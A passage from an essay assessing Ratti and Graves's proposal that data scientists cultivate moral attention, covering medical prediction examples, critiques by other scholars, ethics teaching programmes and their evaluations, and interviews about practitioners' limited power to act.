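Graves and Ratti want the team to settle such matters by thinking about the patients' lives. Missed cases are worse when a disease is serious and doctors can treat it early, while false alarms are worse when it is harmless and follow-up is expensive. What a flagged patient will receive also matters. They suggest that, among poor patients, cutting drug prices by 90% might save more lives than a free heart-monitoring watch with a large monthly bill.

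Their breast cancer example shows the limits of this. They say a less demanding threshold may give women more time to seek medical advice in an area where treatment is hard to get. But a positive result may also be an unbearable psychological burden, which favors a stricter threshold. Moral attention reveals both considerations but not which matters more. Graves and Ratti accept this, and expect data scientists with different values to reach different conclusions.

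### Ethics or good statistics?

A careful statistician would do much of this anyway. She would check whether the 20% of records she was about to skip resembled the rest, and she would worry about patients with few tests. Ratti and Graves largely concede this. For the scans, they say that professional and project requirements call for the same thing as ethics. They also think that knowledge of healthcare alone should lead a team to distinguish smartphones from other mobile phones, because the difference affects patients' access to health information. So their examples cannot show that moral attention would help a competent team notice anything it would otherwise miss. At most they suggest that moral attention is one way to become competent, since someone who pictures a patient without a car is more likely to think of recording transport.

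In a 2022 commentary on the paper, Curzer and Epstein distinguish between protecting the disadvantaged and protecting the data. In *Who Is a Good Data Scientist?*, Graves and Ratti (2022) summarise the commentary's argument that focusing on the disadvantaged at the expense of good science can harm everyone whom medical science affects, including the disadvantaged. Curzer and Epstein therefore want ethical data scientists to aim for "accurate data and scientifically sound data analysis" and to minimise errors, bias and outside influence. This includes finding errors caused by neglecting disadvantaged groups.

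On this view, the team should still process the scans, because a rate of 10% is wrong when the true rate is 16%. This view also has an advantage over an appeal to sympathy. A team moved by sympathy for underserved neighbourhoods might assume that patients there lack transport and offer lifts to the wrong people.

Graves and Ratti agree with several of Curzer and Epstein's points but object to the separation of ethics from epistemology, which concerns knowledge and evidence. They argue that the two cannot be separated in data science, and that this affects the responsibility of medical data scientists. Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, make a related complaint about the literature on medical machine learning. They argue that a common approach examines how problems of knowledge cause ethical problems but neglects the influence in the other direction.

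The cost algorithm supports Graves and Ratti's view. Its spending data were accurate and its predictions were good, so protecting the data in a narrow sense would have left the bias in place. Curzer and Epstein could answer that sound analysis includes choosing a label that measures what the programme is for. But then someone has to decide whether the programme exists to save money or to help the sickest patients, which is partly a moral question.

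People still have to make this decision, even with better statistical tools. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests a measure called AEquity on the same problem and finds that it can identify the least biased of three labels from the data of only 1,024 patients. That is useful, but people had to include chronic conditions among the possible labels and decide to compare Black patients with white ones.

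Ratti and Graves's own paper includes a harder test of the claim that ethics and epistemology are inseparable. They point out that a team could use the same methods to find expensive patients so that a company can spend less on them. They admit that technically good practice can more easily differ from morally good practice in this case. The team might process every scan, handle the missing data perfectly and predict costs very accurately. If the company then makes it harder for these patients to get care, the team's good work leaves them worse off, because a less accurate model would have missed some of them.

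This is a problem for Curzer and Epstein if they think that ethics requires only accurate data and sound analysis from a data scientist. It also limits what Graves and Ratti can claim. If by "cannot be separated" they mean that good data science is always morally good, their own example is a counterexample. Their claim is easier to defend if they mean that a team cannot decide what to predict, or which errors matter most, without making value judgements. The team that looks for expensive patients has also made such a judgement, or has accepted one from its client.

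Ratti and Graves hope that moral attention can at least reduce the harm in such cases, or lead to a creative solution that meets both economic and moral needs. They do not describe such a solution, but Obermeyer and colleagues tested something close to one. Their model of avoidable costs identified patients who were likely to need emergency visits and hospital stays, which good care can often prevent. A company that wants to save money has good reason to use this model, and it raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. The model that predicted chronic conditions raised that share to 26.7%, so the company would still have to choose between the two models.

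## Whether moral attention can be taught and acted on

In the health-record cases, somebody had to ask what a low bill or a missing test meant for the patient. Ratti and Graves think data scientists can learn to ask such questions the way they learn to code. In their 2021 paper, they explain why this should work but don't test any training, so evidence that it does work has to come from elsewhere.

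### Learning from someone who can already do it

The comparison with skill comes from Julia Annas's *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). On Annas's account, a learner practises under someone who is already good at the task, but has to do more than copy. She also has to want to improve, which Annas calls the "drive to aspire", and to ask why the expert does things a certain way. Knowing the reasons lets her handle cases the expert never showed her. Suppose a junior data scientist sees a colleague delete a column from a set of patient records. If he explains that the hospital filled in that column after the diagnosis, so it reveals what the model is supposed to predict, she can look for the same fault in any data set.

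Annas compares how people acquire skills and virtues, but the two can still be different things. Bezuidenhout and Ratti are puzzled by a programme at MIT that teaches ethics as a skill and appeals to Aristotle's *techne*, or craft. For Aristotle, a craft aims at a product, such as a chair, whereas acting well is its own end. Bezuidenhout and Ratti worry that treating ethics as a craft brings back the idea that ethics is a set of rules.

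Coding and ethics also differ in how quickly learners discover their mistakes. Broken code often fails within seconds. But if the loan team deletes the seasonal workers' applications, the program still runs without errors, and the team will never meet the woman whom the model turns down a year later. Ratti and Graves warn that practice without guidance can reinforce bad habits, and this seems especially likely when learners don't hear about the results. Learners therefore need exemplars even more in ethics than in coding.

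Ratti and Graves want data ethics to come from practising data scientists, with ethicists only helping them work it out, but they know of no tradition of data scientists who teach ethics as part of their technical work. In place of such exemplars, they offer questions about how each technical step affects people's capabilities, which they hope will "stimulate data scientists to go in the right direction".

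That is a reasonable hope, but questions cannot do everything an exemplar does. They can draw people's attention to something they would have missed, but people can still answer badly without realizing it. Suppose a trainee on the loan team asks whether a refusal affects an applicant's control over her environment. He decides that it doesn't, because she can apply elsewhere. A colleague with ten years in lending might know that the other banks in the region use the same software. The question is a good way to start that conversation, but the trainee still needs the colleague's knowledge to judge his answer.

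### Two weeks of exercises

The most concrete teaching proposal comes from the CODATA-RDA Schools for Research Data Science, two-week residential courses for early-career researchers, many from low- and middle-income countries. Bezuidenhout designed the ethics teaching. The version that Bezuidenhout and Ratti described in 2020 had only 3.5 hours of formal instruction. Two lectures introduce broad issues, such as algorithmic bias, and the idea that researchers have rights and duties as members of a community. After the computing modules, students spend 15 minutes discussing an ethical question about what they have just learned to do. They answer on sticky notes, in live votes or in mind maps.

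Bezuidenhout and Ratti (2024), in *Character comes from practice*, describe a later version with five hours of instruction and five steps:

1. Students get a general idea of what ethics and moral abilities are, with little philosophical vocabulary.
2. They connect ethics with small technical tasks.
3. They examine how their workplace affects what they do, and list their concerns anonymously in a shared document. Some mention a lack of mentors, others a lack of support for archiving data.
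4. They discuss how to change the tasks or the workplace.
5. They work out how to find mentors and exemplars, if necessary outside their own institution.

One exercise for the second step concerns GitHub, a code-sharing platform that restricts users in countries under US sanctions. Students vote on whether this is a reason not to use it, with options ranging from "no, it's not my problem" to yes, because shutting researchers out is unjust. They then discuss the result. In another exercise, students consider what could go wrong when someone makes charts in the programming language R. She may produce a misleading chart because she lacks training, or fail to check it because she is in a hurry. Students look for the right behaviour between doing too little and too much, following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices.

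These exercises train judgment more directly than attention. In the GitHub question, students learn that there is an ethical problem and then say what they think of it. Weaver (2026), in *Beyond technical fixes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, criticizes most data science ethics curricula for assuming that someone has already identified the problem as ethical. An exercise that trained attention more directly would give students the loan applications to clean, without mentioning ethics, and see who checked which applicants the cleaning removed. Bezuidenhout and Ratti could reply that repetition can train attention, because a student who hears such a question after every module may start to ask it herself.

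A two-week summer school leaves little time for habituation, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. The 2024 chapter describes a more modest goal of "proto-virtues", preliminary abilities that can become virtues with more practice. Bezuidenhout and Ratti point out that nobody objects to short technical courses for failing to produce experts. This is a fair defence, but someone who has taken a short course in R usually goes on to use R at work, where colleagues may review her code. Someone who has attended the summer school will keep practising moral attention only if someone at work expects it or if she is unusually determined.

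Ratti and Graves think undergraduates mostly copy established techniques, and that scientists acquire flexible skills later, in graduate school or on the job. If moral abilities develop as technical ones do, much of the moral training will have to happen at work too. Bezuidenhout and Ratti would like to extend their own training to whole degree programmes. That would help, but the training would still end at graduation.

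By the time of the chapter, 16 schools had taught more than 500 people. Neither publication reports whether the exercises changed what those people notice or do.

### What the evaluations measure

Researchers have also evaluated "embedded ethics", which puts ethics sessions into ordinary technical courses. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reviews these evaluations and finds that most rely on students' self-reports. After the pilot of Harvard's programme, for instance, 85% of students agreed that the ethics lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues discussed.

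The same review describes a 2023 study in which Horton and colleagues compared one ethics module with several, using a questionnaire about students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. The first module reliably helped. Further modules in the same semester did not make students more confident, and scores fell between semesters until a new module restored them. This is not the pattern one would expect from a skill that builds with practice, but confidence is a poor guide to skill, and students who notice more problems may well feel less sure that they can handle them.

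In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), people who had completed ethics courses scored higher than people who had not on two parts of the index, "personal effectiveness" (β = 0.30) and "system responsiveness" (β = 0.27), after controls for demographics and student status. However, people who choose an ethics course may already have differed from the others. The study also groups together everything from full courses to brief modules, so it provides little evidence about which kind of teaching works.

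*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) comes closer to moral attention because it measures awareness of ethical issues and reasoning about consequences. Participants discussed technology design in groups that included AI agents. Awareness (Cohen's d = 1.43) and reasoning (d = 1.28) both rose sharply; researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. But these figures compare the same people before and after the activity, and someone who has just spent a session discussing ethics will probably look for ethical issues when the researchers ask again. It is much harder to know what she would notice months later, while cleaning a file on a deadline.

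What matters most for Ratti and Graves is whether ethics teaching changes how people work, and evidence of this is still missing in at least one part of computer science. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) describes the deepest claim of embedded ethics as producing graduates who reason ethically about the systems they build, and reports no known test of this claim for theory courses. There is some evidence so far that teaching raises interest and awareness for a while, but little evidence on whether it changes anyone's work.

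### Is noticing the main problem?

Training in attention is most useful if data scientists often fail to notice ethical issues. In *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, Barocas and boyd object to critics who blame most ethical problems in data science on carelessness. The data scientists they interviewed deliberated constantly in their routine work. They asked where the data came from, whether it covered the whole population, what error rate they could defend, and when to give up some accuracy for a model people can interpret. Many did not call this ethics, and when the interviewers pressed them about ethics directly, they said it was not their area.

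If experienced data scientists already ask whom a data set leaves out, there are more potential exemplars than the 2021 paper suggests, which helps Ratti and Graves's case. But these data scientists may not teach learners the right reasons for asking. A junior colleague who hears that gaps in the data make a model inaccurate will look for gaps, but may not question a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing, such as the algorithm that used patients' costs to measure their needs.

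Barocas and boyd also describe a risk score used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white defendants. The company behind the score replied that it predicted reoffending equally accurately for both groups. Researchers have since shown that, in most situations, a score cannot be equally accurate for both groups and also have equal rates of false alarms and missed cases. Noticing the disparity early would not have solved the problem, because the developer would still have had to decide which kind of fairness to give up.

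Weaver's interviews give a less flattering picture of the profession. She listed 20 experienced data scientists from her professional network who also taught data science, and contacted them in random order until she had interviewed nine. She then coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes. One interviewee felt "woefully unprepared" for ethical issues. Another said that the most common failing was never considering ethics at all, rather than reasoning badly about it, and that having the "switch turned on" was 90% of the battle.

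Neither set of interviews can show how common this failing is, because people cannot report what they did not notice. Weaver's sample is also small and unusual. Her interviewees were teachers who had agreed to talk about ethics, and all could describe ethical issues from their own work.

One interviewee recalled a disagreement with a colleague about a company that wanted to classify the actors in car advertisements by age, gender and race. The interviewee thought this could help people of colour see advertisements that included them. The colleague refused, because someone might later use the results to justify discrimination in hiring actors, and said they would never use race in a model. Both had imagined how the model would affect other people, as moral attention requires. More attention might have helped each see the other's point, but it would not have settled what they should do.

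### Noticing without the power to act

Most of Weaver's interviewees thought their organisation should be responsible for ethics, and only two saw themselves as mainly responsible for it. One felt ethical decisions were "a little bit above your pay grade". Another admitted to choosing the easiest option when rules were ambiguous. A third had received ethics training at work but had never seen ethics "built into a workflow".

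The interviewee who talked about a switch had been luckier. Their first boss was willing to drop a client over an ethical concern, and they had never had to worry much about money. That boss seems to be the kind of exemplar Ratti and Graves are looking for. But she had the authority to turn work down, which a junior employee who learned to notice the same problems would not automatically have.

Weaver objects that virtue ethics in general puts a heavy burden on individuals and lets institutions evade responsibility. She wants ethics education to cover power and structural injustice as well as personal conduct. Ratti has moved in a similar direction since 2021. Ratti and Ferdman consider an employee who knows what she ought to do but works for a company that likes to "move fast and break things" and prevents her from doing it. They fear that ethics teaching can leave such people feeling powerless.

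Their 2024 proposal therefore adds "civic sensibility" to moral attention, meaning the ability to act well as a citizen and as a member of a profession. Examples include raising concerns about intrusive surveillance, refusing to work for bad actors, and joining with others to change how the industry works. In class, students first identify the moral problem in a technical case and discuss what they would do, then consider the problem at the level of society and discuss what needs to change.

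This is an improvement, because some of the causes of a biased model lie far outside the team that builds it. But Ratti and Ferdman hope to foster a *sense* of agency, which a student can gain without gaining any power. She may even feel worse once she sees how much would have to change. The collective steps are the most promising part of the proposal, because an employer can ignore one worried data scientist much more easily than a whole team.

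In 2021, Ratti and Graves answered a different objection, that their training is unrealistic because data scientists would need to know so much about the social side of healthcare. They reply that data scientists should learn the basics of any field they work in and should not assume that a system built for one setting will suit another. They also argue that data scientists should be humble, because they cannot know everything and may not be in a position to decide how to weigh the considerations they notice. The people a system affects should therefore help design it, along with social scientists, who better understand how institutions shape people's lives.

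A social scientist might know, for instance, that patients in some neighbourhoods lack transport, but data scientists would still be needed to connect that knowledge with a technical choice such as leaving out the scanned records.

This is a good answer to the worry about knowledge. It also meets part of Weaver's criticism, because Ratti and Graves present the training as only a first step and do not ask data scientists to design systems alone. It does much less to answer the worry about power. Somebody has to organise the discussion, pay for people's time and accept the outcome, and Ratti and Graves leave the details for another article. If a company is rushing to finish a model and holds no such discussion, a data scientist who notices a problem has nowhere to raise it.

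One of Weaver's interviewees suggests a modest remedy, a checklist for every project that includes thinking through the ethical side. If a company required a written answer before it released a model, its data scientists would have a regular reason to practise moral attention and a place to record what they notice. But people can follow such a rule mindlessly. Another interviewee, who reviews academic papers, said that authors often add the ethics paragraph at the end as a formality, and that reviewers generally don't look at it. Someone with the authority to delay the release would therefore need to read the checklist.
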